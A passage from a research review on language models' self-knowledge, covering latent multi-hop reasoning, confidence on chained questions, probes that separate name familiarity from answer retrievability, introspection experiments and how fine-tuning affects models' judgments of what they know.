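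These controls don't rule out a direct link between the song and the mother. To exclude such links, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found signs of both routes. Their small Llama model often gave the correct birth year of a film's director with no detectable trace of the director's name in its hidden states.

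In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all the training text. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For people who appeared only in separate biographies, the models answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of questions that linked two facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. In the best condition, accuracy on new two-link questions about those people rose to 76%, but it stayed at 1% for everyone else, so the models had not learned a general way to combine facts. These failures could not have been predicted from how familiar the models were with the names and single facts.

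A model may be unable to use a fact in a chain because of where it stores the fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer network on symbolic facts and some two-link chains. The network had usually identified the bridge entity by layer 5, so the remaining layers had to recall the second fact. But when the network learned a single fact, its lower layers recalled it and its upper layers only turned the result into an output. The network could therefore complete new chains only if the second fact had already been the second link of a chain in training. Feeding the hidden states through the same layers again largely solved the problem, because the layers that had learned the fact could then use the bridge entity.

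### How models from 2025 and 2026 perform

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that large models can combine facts without writing out intermediate steps. The questions combined facts that rarely occur together. One was "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Always giving the most common answer would have been correct less than 5% of the time. The models had to answer immediately, but in some runs Greenblatt added irrelevant text after the question (a count from 1 to 300) to give the models more tokens to process before answering.

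| Model | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, without added text | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with added text | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without added text | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with added text | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on questions with four links. The Gemini figures are slightly uncertain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted replies with visible reasoning as wrong, and thought hidden reasoning was unlikely to have greatly inflated the results.

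Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly. If it joined facts perfectly and its few errors were independent, it would complete about 99% of the two-link chains. Without written reasoning, it did worse than Claude Opus 4, which means it completed fewer than 31%. When it could reason in writing, it answered 96.8% of all the chained questions correctly. A confidence estimate based only on whether the model knew the individual facts would therefore be nearly right for answers with written reasoning, but more than 65 percentage points too high for answers without it. This estimate is hypothetical, because Greenblatt measured the model's accuracy and not its confidence.

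Written reasoning usually narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed reasoning models up to 2,000 tokens. They found a gap of 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o, which answered directly. For DeepSeek's models, the gap was 31% with reasoning and 41% without. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models with 8 billion parameters three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year that required combining one of each. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The best models reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. These models had received only general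 pretraining on a trillion tokens. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 could follow two or three links perfectly when the prompt supplied tables of the facts and repeated them, so not all language models have this weakness.

### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Few experiments measure confidence on the same chains and links, and accuracy results alone can't show whether a model recognizes its own failures. The most direct test is by Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They used 1,500 two-link questions and asked a Qwen reasoning model each one 16 times. They also asked the second link on its own, after supplying the correct answer to the first. A consistent judge should satisfy

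confidence in the chain = confidence in the first link × confidence in the second, given the first

The model's stated confidence was close to 1 for almost everything, so its confidence on two-fact questions differed from the product of its confidences on the separate facts by only 0.06 on average. This small gap is not good evidence of consistency, since confidence barely fell when the model had to join two facts, as the familiarity reading predicts. However, stated confidence was nearly as uninformative on ordinary single-fact questions, where its AUROC was 0.56. The model may claim near certainty about every answer, whether or not the names are familiar.

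Matta and colleagues also measured confidence by how often the 16 answers agreed. This measure was much better on single-fact questions, with an AUROC of 0.83, but it differed from the product by 0.26 on average. For 31% of the chains, the model's answers agreed more on the full question than on the second link alone, even though the second link should be easier because it supplies the first answer. In smaller tests of five other models, this happened for 14% to 40% of the chains.

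Some of these cases, which Matta and colleagues treat as violations of probability theory, may have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Spielberg directed an obscure film. When asked where the film's director was born, it will confidently give Spielberg's birthplace. If the researchers then name the real director, about whom the model knows little, its confidence should fall. The model is wrong about who directed the film, but its two levels of confidence are consistent with each other. A familiar but mistaken bridge entity can therefore make a model more confident about a chain than about its correct second half.

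Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, used a version of P(True) to ask twelve models whether their own answers to four sets of multi-step questions were correct. They found no significant correlation between the models' average ratings and their accuracy on any of the four sets. With only twelve models, this comparison could miss a moderate correlation, and it doesn't show how well any one model's ratings separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

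Comparing two answers worked better. The researchers asked each question directly and then in steps, inserting the model's answer to the first step into the second. For "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", a model might answer Eleanor Roosevelt directly, but name Harry Truman and then Bess Truman when asked in steps. Across the models, the rate of agreement between the two answers correlated with accuracy at 0.86 to 0.94. Agreement also helped predict which individual answers were right, beyond what repeated sampling revealed. Models evidently produce information about their failures that their self-ratings don't capture, though the researchers had to ask extra questions to get it.

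Models that search for evidence provide a more indirect test, because they must judge when they have found enough. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found that several models stopped searching too early more often as scientific questions required more links. The problem was worst in GPT-5, mainly on questions with three and four links, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained fairly stable. Accuracy was 61.5% when models stopped too early and 74.2% when they stopped at the right time. This pattern resembles the growing overconfidence in the worked example, but it concerns retrieved documents rather than facts in the models' parameters.

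These results support the claim that confidence can fail to follow accuracy on chained questions. They don't show that familiar names cause this, because none of the experiments varied familiarity while keeping the difficulty of the chain fixed. It is also only an inference that models would be similarly overconfident about intersections and false premises. Jung and Gonen found that models accept invented terms more readily when a question assumes the terms exist. This makes the inference plausible for false premises, but their terms were unfamiliar, while Hitchcock and Hanks are familiar names.

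### When reasoning in steps reveals a missing link

A defender of models' self-knowledge can reply that it is unfair to test a model's judgment without letting it write out the steps. A model that writes them out can find that it doesn't know a film's director, or that it knows the director but not the director's birthplace, and then decline to answer.

Reasoning helps most when the model knows every link but can't join them without writing out the steps. Once it has written the name of the bridge entity, its early layers can process that name like any other name in the text, which avoids the problem that Zhang, Wang and colleagues identified. Reasoning can also help a model recall the links themselves. Calderon and colleagues compare this to how people recall a word on the tip of the tongue by thinking of related things. If the model in the worked example joined links perfectly, its accuracy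 on two-link chains would rise from 49% to 81%, and multiplying its confidence in the two links would give a calibrated estimate.

When a model lacks one of the facts needed to answer a question, reasoning helps only if the model detects the gap. Writing out the name of an obscure director gives even a model that judges by familiarity a reason to decline. But if the director is famous and the model has the wrong birthplace, a model that judges by familiarity will accept the error, just as it would if asked for the birthplace directly. A model that gets better at declining after it reasons may therefore still be relying on familiarity at each step.

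A model that finds one of the facts it needs can also become too confident about the rest. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Lathkar's finding that confirming one intermediate fact could increase the rate of confident wrong answers, and that complete evidence then reduced it. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sometimes took the right number of steps but got only some of them right.

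To find a film that two actors share, a model can list each actor's films and compare the lists. If the lists don't overlap, the model can't tell from them whether no shared film exists or it left one out. A model can detect a false premise by reasoning more reliably when it recalls a fact that rules the premise out. For example, Hitchcock's last film came out before Hanks's first, so a model that knows both dates can conclude that the two never made a film together, even if it can't list all of either man's films.

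## Separating familiarity from self-knowledge in experiments

Chained questions can mislead a model's judgment for reasons other than familiar names, since some chains are harder than others. To find out whether a judgment follows familiarity, researchers have to hold familiarity fixed while varying how easily the model can retrieve the answer. They can compare equally popular subjects, or different questions about the same subject. They can also measure how well the question alone predicts the model's success, or test whether a second model predicts that success as well as the first model does.

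### Comparing equally popular subjects

The simplest control is to compare right and wrong answers about subjects with similar numbers of page views. Sorting subjects into broad bands does this only crudely, because subjects in a band from 10,000 to 100,000 monthly views can still differ tenfold in page views.

Names matched exactly on page views can still differ in how familiar they are to a model. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, the rank correlation between a name's page views and the probability that a model assigned to it averaged 0.70. Squaring this gives 0.49, so page views account for only about half of the variation in how names rank by probability. In the model with the weakest correlation (0.51), they account for about a quarter.

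The remaining variation can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose 20 subjects have the same number of page views, but a model recognizes only ten of them. It correctly answers a question about seven of the ten it recognizes and two of the ten it doesn't. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 99 pairs. A judge that detects only recognition ranks 56 of these pairs correctly and ties on 37, so its AUROC is (56 + 0.5 × 37) / 99, or about 0.75. An AUROC above 0.5 among equally popular subjects therefore doesn't refute the strong version of the familiarity reading.

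In Brzezinka's study of famous and obscure Polish entities, the familiarity signal still helped predict errors in both Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after adjusting for page views and entity type. For Bielik, the signal was also a better basis than popularity for deciding when to answer. Familiarity thus predicts errors that popularity misses, but these results don't show whether a model's judgment contains anything beyond familiarity.

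### A probe that reads only the name

Gottesman and Geva (2024) made an early comparison of popularity with a model's internal states in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They took 3,472 subjects from PopQA, wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each, and recorded the share of each subject's questions that a model answered correctly. They then trained a probe called KEEN to predict that share. Its only input was the model's hidden states for the subject's name in the sentence "This document describes [name]", averaged over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model.

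In six older models, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy per subject at 0.58 to 0.68, while raw page views correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32. Based on the squared correlations, the probe accounted for 34% to 46% of the variation in accuracy and page views for 6% to 10%.

The comparison put popularity at a disadvantage, however, because page views range over several orders of magnitude and an ordinary correlation measures how well the points fit a straight line. Suppose four subjects have 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 views, and a model's accuracy on them is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation between accuracy and views is 0.82, but it rises to 1 with the logarithm of views. Gottesman and Geva report in a footnote that they also tried a logarithmic scale. When they predicted how much of a biography written by Vicuna 13B was true, it raised the correlation for page views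 from 0.37 to 0.65, close to the probe's 0.66. The probe kept a clearer lead in their other comparisons.

KEEN is therefore evidence that a model's internal states reveal more about its knowledge than the subject's popularity does. But it can't separate familiarity from retrievability, because it gives a subject one score for all questions. Gottesman and Geva point out that a score of 55% for Napoleon doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended. They also found that two models hedged more often on questions about subjects with low scores, as the familiarity reading predicts.

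### Different questions about the same subject

Asking several questions about one subject keeps the familiarity of its name constant. If researchers compare right and wrong answers only within each subject, a judge like KEEN gives both answers in every pair the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The type of fact still varies, though. Suppose a model can name the birthplace but not the spouse for 70 people, and the spouse but not the birthplace for 30 others. A judge that always scores birthplace questions higher ranks 70 of the 100 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.70, without using any information about individual people. The crossed comparison suggested for testing "known answer" features, which uses two people and two types of fact, removes this advantage because the judge raises birthplace scores equally for both people.

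The familiarity of the combination is harder to remove. If a model's training text often mentions where a certain person was born, a question about that person's birthplace may be familiar to the model, and the same text usually makes the answer retrievable. Familiarity occurs without a retrievable correct answer, or the reverse, mainly in unusual cases, such as facts that a model can recall in only one direction, or questions that it answers wrongly because of a strong learned association.

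### Recognition and accuracy in the Bielik models

Brzezinka tried a similar control in a small, single-author preprint on four Polish Bielik models. The study covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, but Brzezinka graded only the answers about athletes. Brzezinka always asked who the athlete was, so the type of fact could not vary. Some of the athletes were famous, some were invented, and 42 were real but obscure.

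One of its measures needs no training. It takes the activity *a* of each neuron in a layer at the end of the prompt and computes

share of neuron i = aᵢ² / sum of all a²

concentration = sum of all squared shares

The concentration is 1 if only one of four neurons is active, and 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, if all four are equally active. Activity is more spread out for unfamiliar names. The better of this measure and a closely related one separated famous from obscure real athletes with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 in all four models. Both groups had real names, so made-up spelling can't explain the difference. But the same measures also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, so they evidently also depend on something about the form of a name.

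Recognition was nearly perfect at every model size, while the number of famous athletes described fully correctly rose from 0 to 19 of 42. These counts are probably too low. The grader, another language model, had a one-line instruction and no allowance for answers that the length limit had cut off. Under the more lenient grading, there were enough right and wrong descriptions to test whether a probe could tell them apart among famous athletes alone:

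| Model size | Athletes described wrongly / correctly | Probe's AUROC | AUROC with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 36 / 6 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 4.5 billion | 26 / 16 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 7 billion | 18 / 24 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 11 billion | 9 / 33 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The last column shows the AUROC that the same procedure reached on shuffled labels, which is well above 0.5 because the procedure picks the best of many layers. In two of the four models, the probe did worse on the real labels than on shuffled ones. The 0.93 for the largest model depends on only nine wrongly described athletes, and with so few, chance alone would typically shift even a single layer's AUROC by about 0.11. When Brzezinka required only four correct answers out of five, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.81, below the 0.87 for shuffled labels.

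Agreement among a model's five answers appeared to predict accuracy better, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models, but this isn't evidence that agreement detects anything beyond familiarity. The test covered all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. If every answer about those athletes counted as wrong, separating famous names from the rest would be enough to score about 0.89 for the largest model, where agreement scored 0.87.

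The Bielik models refused only twice in 2,520 answers, which may be partly because the prompt required a one-sentence answer. But Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompt, consistently declined to describe 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones. Brzezinka attributes the difference to how developers trained the models.

### Predicting success from the question alone

A probe can also succeed by learning which kinds of question a model usually gets right. To measure this effect, Seo and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B answer questions from six datasets. They then encoded the same questions with sBERT, which represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, and trained a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether LLaMA's answer would be right. sBERT has only 22.7 million parameters, so it can store few facts, and it has no access to LLaMA's hidden states.

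The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 on Mintaka, a set of varied trivia questions, to 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of simple facts sorted into 31 topics. Many published probes had scored above 0.80 on such datasets. Much of their success may therefore have come from information in the questions rather than the models' self-knowledge.

LLaMA's accuracy on ParaRel was close to 0% or 100% for many topics, partly because of errors in the dataset. For example, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", so "mathematics" is marked wrong even though he was also a mathematician. A classifier can then learn to predict failure for every question about someone's field.

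In some tests of self-knowledge, the correct verdict depends only on the question, not on what the model knows. Seo and colleagues criticize one such dataset, SelfAware, which asks models to recognize unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct verdict is the same for every model, so the test measures reading comprehension.

To estimate how much a probe on the model itself adds, they subtracted one score from the other:

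model-side contribution = AUROC of the probe on LLaMA − AUROC of the classifier on sBERT

They also made versions with fewer shortcuts of some datasets, by testing on topics absent from training or by removing questions with only two possible answers. The table rounds each difference separately.

| Dataset | Probe on LLaMA | Question alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same topics in training and test | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
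| ParaRel, new topics in test | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, without two-choice questions | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Explain, same topics | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

On ParaRel, the probe performed much worse on new topics, but the difference doubled. Seo and colleagues take this to mean that a probe relies more on model-side information when the question offers fewer shortcuts. The pattern was reversed on Explain, which asks for a free-form description of a subject, and they conclude that probes generalize poorly to long answers.

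A simpler signal generalized better than the probe. When LLaMA was told to answer in one word, the average probability of its most likely first tokens had an AUROC of 0.73 on ParaRel's new topics. This may be because a single number can hold little information about the topic.

### Whether the two contributions add up

The subtraction assumes that the question-side and model-side contributions add up to the probe's score. Raw AUROCs can't be added this way, because two useless sources would score 0.5 each and add up to a perfect 1. The sum makes sense only if each score is measured from 0.5, the chance level. On ParaRel, the probe is then 0.39 above chance, with 0.33 from the question and 0.06 from the model.

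That division still depends on which source is counted first. Suppose the model-side information would score 0.80 if researchers could isolate it. It would contribute 0.30 if counted first, but only 0.06 if counted after the question. The two sources overlap because the topics a model does well on are also the ones it has stored most facts about. Seo and colleagues present their method as Shapley analysis, which divides credit among contributors. A full Shapley value averages over both orders, here (0.30 + 0.06) / 2, or 0.18. Their method uses only the order that counts the question first, so it understates the model's contribution when the sources overlap. Researchers can't calculate the full value because hidden states mix the two kinds of information.

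The two ParaRel differences are also hard to compare, because a score of 0.83 leaves less room for improvement than one of 0.58. The probe removes about 35% of the question-only classifier's ranking errors when training and test share topics, and about 30% when the test topics are new. Measured this way, the model's contribution doesn't grow when the shortcuts disappear.

The choice of measure matters even more on HotpotQA. Without the two-choice questions, the probe leads by 0.18 in AUROC but by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy (76.3% to 76.0%). LLaMA got 71% of these questions wrong, so a predictor could be fairly accurate by nearly always predicting failure.

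The choice of encoder also complicates the comparison. LLaMA probably represents the meaning of the questions better than sBERT does, so part of the difference may reflect better language comprehension and not self-knowledge. A larger encoder would narrow that gap but might itself contain the answers. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, used encoders to predict which true statements a language model would accept. On one set of facts, the best encoder predicted Llama-3.1-8B's judgments with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for Llama's own hidden states. The test contained only about 70 facts, but it suggests that a strong encoder can add factual knowledge as well as represent the text. Some of these encoders are built from large language models, so they may contain many of the same facts.

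This control removes only what anyone could learn from the question. Familiarity is information about the model, so the control does not remove it, and it could account for the entire difference of 0.06 or 0.13.

### Using a second model as the predictor

A second language model of similar ability can read the questions just as well as the first. If both learn from the same record of the first model's successes and failures, the first should predict its own results better than the second does, provided it has private information about what it knows.

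Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because Llama answers 78.3% of the exam correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well as either model.

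When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen was more accurate than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the answers, since it scores 83.5% on the exam. Judging a visible answer partly tests subject knowledge, so the version without answers is a better test of self-knowledge.

Training on other models' records helped predict a model's correctness more than the model's access to itself did. Xiao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the records of eight models, and it predicted which of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.89. The same model reached 0.86 when trained only on Llama's record, and P(True) without training reached 0.81. Predicting correctness seems to be largely a general skill, though these results don't rule out a small contribution from information available only to the model itself.

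### Questions on which two models disagree

Such a contribution would be hard to detect in an ordinary test, because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found this agreement on about 80% of factual questions among three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Signs in Gemma's hidden states that Gemma knows an answer therefore also predict that Llama does.

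They trained probes on each model's hidden states to predict each model's success, using all the questions. On the full test sets, a probe on a model's own hidden states usually predicted that model's success no better than the best probe on another model's hidden states. They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own probe did better for all three models on all three factual datasets. It did not do better on mathematics problems, apparently because a problem's difficulty depends mostly on the problem rather than on the model.

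The mathematics result also weakens an earlier argument against the familiarity explanation. Kadavath and colleagues' predictors did very well on arithmetic, where there is no name to recognize. But if the question itself shows how hard the calculation is, that success is not evidence of self-knowledge either.

The advantage on factual questions is real but small. Ashuach and colleagues report it both as a difference in AUROC and as a share of the possible improvement:

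share = (own probe − other probe) / (1 − other probe)

Dividing the difference by the share gives the other probe's AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, in a version of the test that also included a larger Qwen model, the difference was 0.034 and the share was 6.8%, so the other probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same calculation, the three smaller models' own probes scored roughly 0.50 to 0.57 across the factual datasets, averaged over layers, which means they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones on the questions where self-knowledge would matter most.

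Choosing questions on which the models disagree also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma's hidden states indicate that Gemma knows an answer, its probe will tend to predict that Llama knows it too, but on these questions Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right. Part of the gap may therefore come from Gemma's private information making its probe less accurate, rather than from Llama's private information making Llama's probe more accurate. Either way, at least one model's hidden states must contain information specific to that model.

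This information could still be familiarity, because the models learned from different text and recognize different names. Ashuach and colleagues found that the names and nouns in a question, without its grammar, were enough for much of the probes' success on factual questions. But the advantage began about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and kept growing. In Gemma 2, the separation between known and unknown names leveled off after the early-middle layers, so the later growth in the advantage fits recall somewhat better than recognition.

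### Introspection and predictions about one's own behavior

Researchers have also used a second model to test for introspection more generally. Under the definition in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model M1 knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2 with M1's training data doesn't report it when asked the same question.

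This definition would exclude a judgment based only on how often a name appeared in training, because M2 could count the mentions. But in the experiments, M2 had only examples of M1's behavior, not all of M1's training data. M1 could have an advantage merely because it recognizes different names than M2 does, so the same experiment on factual questions wouldn't separate familiarity from retrievability.

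Binder and colleagues tested models on properties of their own hypothetical outputs, such as the second character of a reply, rather than on factual recall. They trained each model on 30,000 examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's after training on the same kind of examples. Models did poorly when the prediction required reasoning about a long output, such as a story.

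Other tests of this kind have given conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behavior and about each other's, and found that each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its later behavior more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer did.

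A positive result may also reflect similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that models generally predict similar models better, and that every model is most similar to itself. On that view, M1 has an advantage over M2 because prediction improves with similarity, and predicting oneself has no special effect. Researchers could test this by comparing M1 with several other models that resemble it to different degrees.

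The broadest negative result comes from Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). They measured how often models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and asked the models to predict their own rates. The models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions correlated with their own behavior at only 0.27 and with other models' behavior at 0.25. Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking it about itself.

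The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model better (a correlation of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). That comparison favors the other models because averaging several answers cancels out some of their errors. The comparison between 0.27 and 0.25 doesn't have this problem.

Most of these tests concern behavior rather than knowledge, but one part measured how well models answered questions in different academic subjects. A model's results had a correlation of 0.83 with predictions based on other models' results, compared with 0.43 for its own predictions. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a model, so even perfect self-knowledge would have been hard to detect.

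### A design that combines the controls

Researchers could combine the crossed comparison of two people and two types of fact with the other controls as follows:

1. Choose pairs of subjects that the model recognizes about equally well, using measures taken from that model in place of page views.
2. For each pair, find two types of fact such that the model can retrieve only the first for one subject and only the second for the other. To establish this, ask each question many times in several wordings and accept every correct answer.
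3. Record the model's judgment on all four questions before it answers. If the judgment comes from a probe, train the probe on other subjects and other types of fact.
4. Add the scores for the two answerable questions and subtract the scores for the two unanswerable ones. Count how often the result is positive, with a zero counting as half.
5. Repeat the calculation with a small text encoder and a second language model, both trained on the same record of the model's answers.

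In the fourth step, the contributions from the name and the type of fact cancel, so a judge that uses only these is right 50% of the time. A higher rate for the model would show that its judgment reflects the combination of subject and fact. If the encoder or the second model did equally well, this information would be available from outside the model and wouldn't count as self-knowledge.

The best second model would be a twin trained on the same text in a different order. Both models would have had the same exposure to every name and fact, but they would probably differ on some facts they could barely recall. This setup would also come close to Binder and colleagues' definition, in which M2 has M1's training data. If a model predicted its own successes better than its twin predicted them on the questions where the two differed, exposure could not explain the advantage. Each model should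 predict both its own successes and its twin's, since one might be the better predictor overall.

The test would need many more subjects than the Bielik study had. With 42 independent sets of four questions, the standard error of a 50% success rate is √(0.25 / 42), or about 8 percentage points. With 400 sets it is 2.5 points, just small enough to distinguish 55% from chance. The probes in *Masked by Consensus* suggest that an effect could be this small.

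Researchers would also need to know the highest score a perfect judge could get. A model that gives the right answer in six attempts out of ten may seem able to answer in one round of testing and unable in the next. Researchers could find this upper limit by repeating the second step and checking how often its labels change, much as Blandfort and Pawar calculate a noise ceiling for behavior.

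## Changing what a model knows and checking its judgment

When researchers compare questions a model can already answer with questions it can't, they can't be sure that the questions differ only in whether the model has the answer, because they didn't control what it learned. If they instead teach the model a new fact and then ask whether it knows the answer, they know what has changed.

### What teaching a fact should do to a judgment

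Suppose researchers invent a chemist called Ilse Varnholt and train a model on many texts that mention her. The texts give her birthplace but not her university. If the model's judgment depends on whether it can retrieve the answer, it should classify a question about her birthplace as answerable but not one about her university. If its judgment depends on familiarity, it should classify both as answerable, because both contain a name that training has made familiar.

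The university question helps distinguish the two readings, because the training exposed the model to the name without giving it the answer. Both readings predict a "yes" to the birthplace question, so that question alone isn't enough.

Training can also change judgments in ways that neither reading predicts. A model trained on thousands of answered questions may become more inclined to say "yes" to everything, including questions about people the training never mentioned. It may also recognize a question it saw word for word in training. Researchers therefore need to test the model on names it has never seen and questions it was not trained on.

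### New facts and old judgments

Fu and colleagues studied this with six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on factual questions with their correct answers, and measured its judgment before and after with their yes/no score. They then trained the updated models to judge whether they knew an answer, based on whether each model's own answers were correct.

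| Model | Accuracy before and after learning facts | AUROC before | AUROC after learning facts | AUROC after judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
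| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

All seven models became more accurate, but the AUROC fell in six. The largest drop was 0.22, in the 3-billion-parameter model, whose judgments became little better than guessing. Judgment training then raised the AUROC of every model above its starting point.

The rates of both kinds of error rose in the 3-billion-parameter model after it learned the facts. It claimed to know 18% of the answers it got wrong, up from 8% (illusions), and denied knowing 86% of those it got right, up from 68% (omissions). Together with its accuracy, these rates imply that it said "yes" to about 17% of all questions before learning the facts and 16% afterward, although by then it could answer half of them. By the same calculation, "yes" became less common in four models and more common in three. If exposure to names simply made models more confident, "yes" should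 have become more common in all of them.

A more detailed experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model compared 5,000 questions used in training with 1,000 others. On the training questions, accuracy rose from 68% to 87% but the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.46. On the others, accuracy fell from 67% to 55% and the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.52. After training, the model judged almost every question in both sets answerable, so exposure to particular names can't be the main cause. In three more runs with slightly different settings, the AUROC on questions not used in training fell less, to between 0.62 and 0.64.

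Other work suggests that this kind of training can harm both knowledge and judgment. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), teaching models unknown facts lowered their accuracy on other, previously known facts by about 15 percentage points, while training only on known facts did not. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that training on new tasks generally made models' stated confidence less accurate. The drop in AUROC may therefore be partly a side effect of the training method rather than a sign of what the judgment normally depends on.

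Fu and colleagues also used MEMIT, a method that writes facts into a model by editing its parameters. After they edited 200 facts, accuracy on them rose from 3.5% to 64%, while accuracy on unrelated questions hardly changed. If the model's judgment followed retrievability, it should have separated the 128 facts that the model could now produce from the 72 that it couldn't. The AUROC was 0.55, and with so few facts, chance alone would typically shift it by about 0.04. This result is harder to blame on general damage, because the AUROC on unrelated questions fell only from 0.73 to 0.71.

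### Whether the repaired judgment follows the model's state

A model trained to judge whether it knows an answer could learn which kinds of question it usually gets right, rather than how to detect what it knows. Fu and colleagues made this shortcut less useful by training the judgment on several versions of the model, saved as it learned new facts. The correct judgment for the same question could be "no" for an early version and "yes" for a later one, so a judgment based only on the question's wording couldn't be right for both.

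Fu and colleagues combined this judgment training with a gentler way of teaching facts, which corrected only the wrong part of the model's own answers. Adding the judgment training raised the AUROC on untaught questions from 0.60, the result with the gentler method alone, to 0.77. They did not run a control like Seo and colleagues' text encoder, which had no access to the model, so some of that success may still come from the questions themselves.

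The judge also needed retraining as the model learned new facts. When the model learned three batches of facts in turn, the AUROC of a judge trained after the first batch fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and the share of wrongly answered questions that it judged answerable rose from 46% to 75%. A judge retrained after each batch kept its AUROC near 0.80 and lowered that share to 20%. The first judge's rule for assessing the model's knowledge evidently did not stay accurate as that knowledge changed.

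### Where the judgment forms

To find which layers affect the judgment, Fu and colleagues corrupted the hidden states of the subject's name, then restored hidden states one layer at a time and checked whether the original yes/no judgment returned. In the 28-layer, 7-billion-parameter model, restoration had the largest effect at layer 20 or 21 for all six versions of the prompt. Kevin Meng and colleagues had earlier located stored facts about a third of the way through a model. Fu and colleagues conclude that the judgment assesses the model's knowledge and is not simply part of recalling the fact.

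The difference in depth doesn't show what the judgment depends on. A familiarity signal can form early, as it does in Gemma 2, but the model must still carry it to the end of the prompt and turn it into a "yes" or "no". A judgment based on familiarity could therefore also peak in late layers. Corrupting the name doesn't distinguish between the two readings either, because it removes both the model's recognition of the subject and its access to facts about it.

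### Training on articles about one subject

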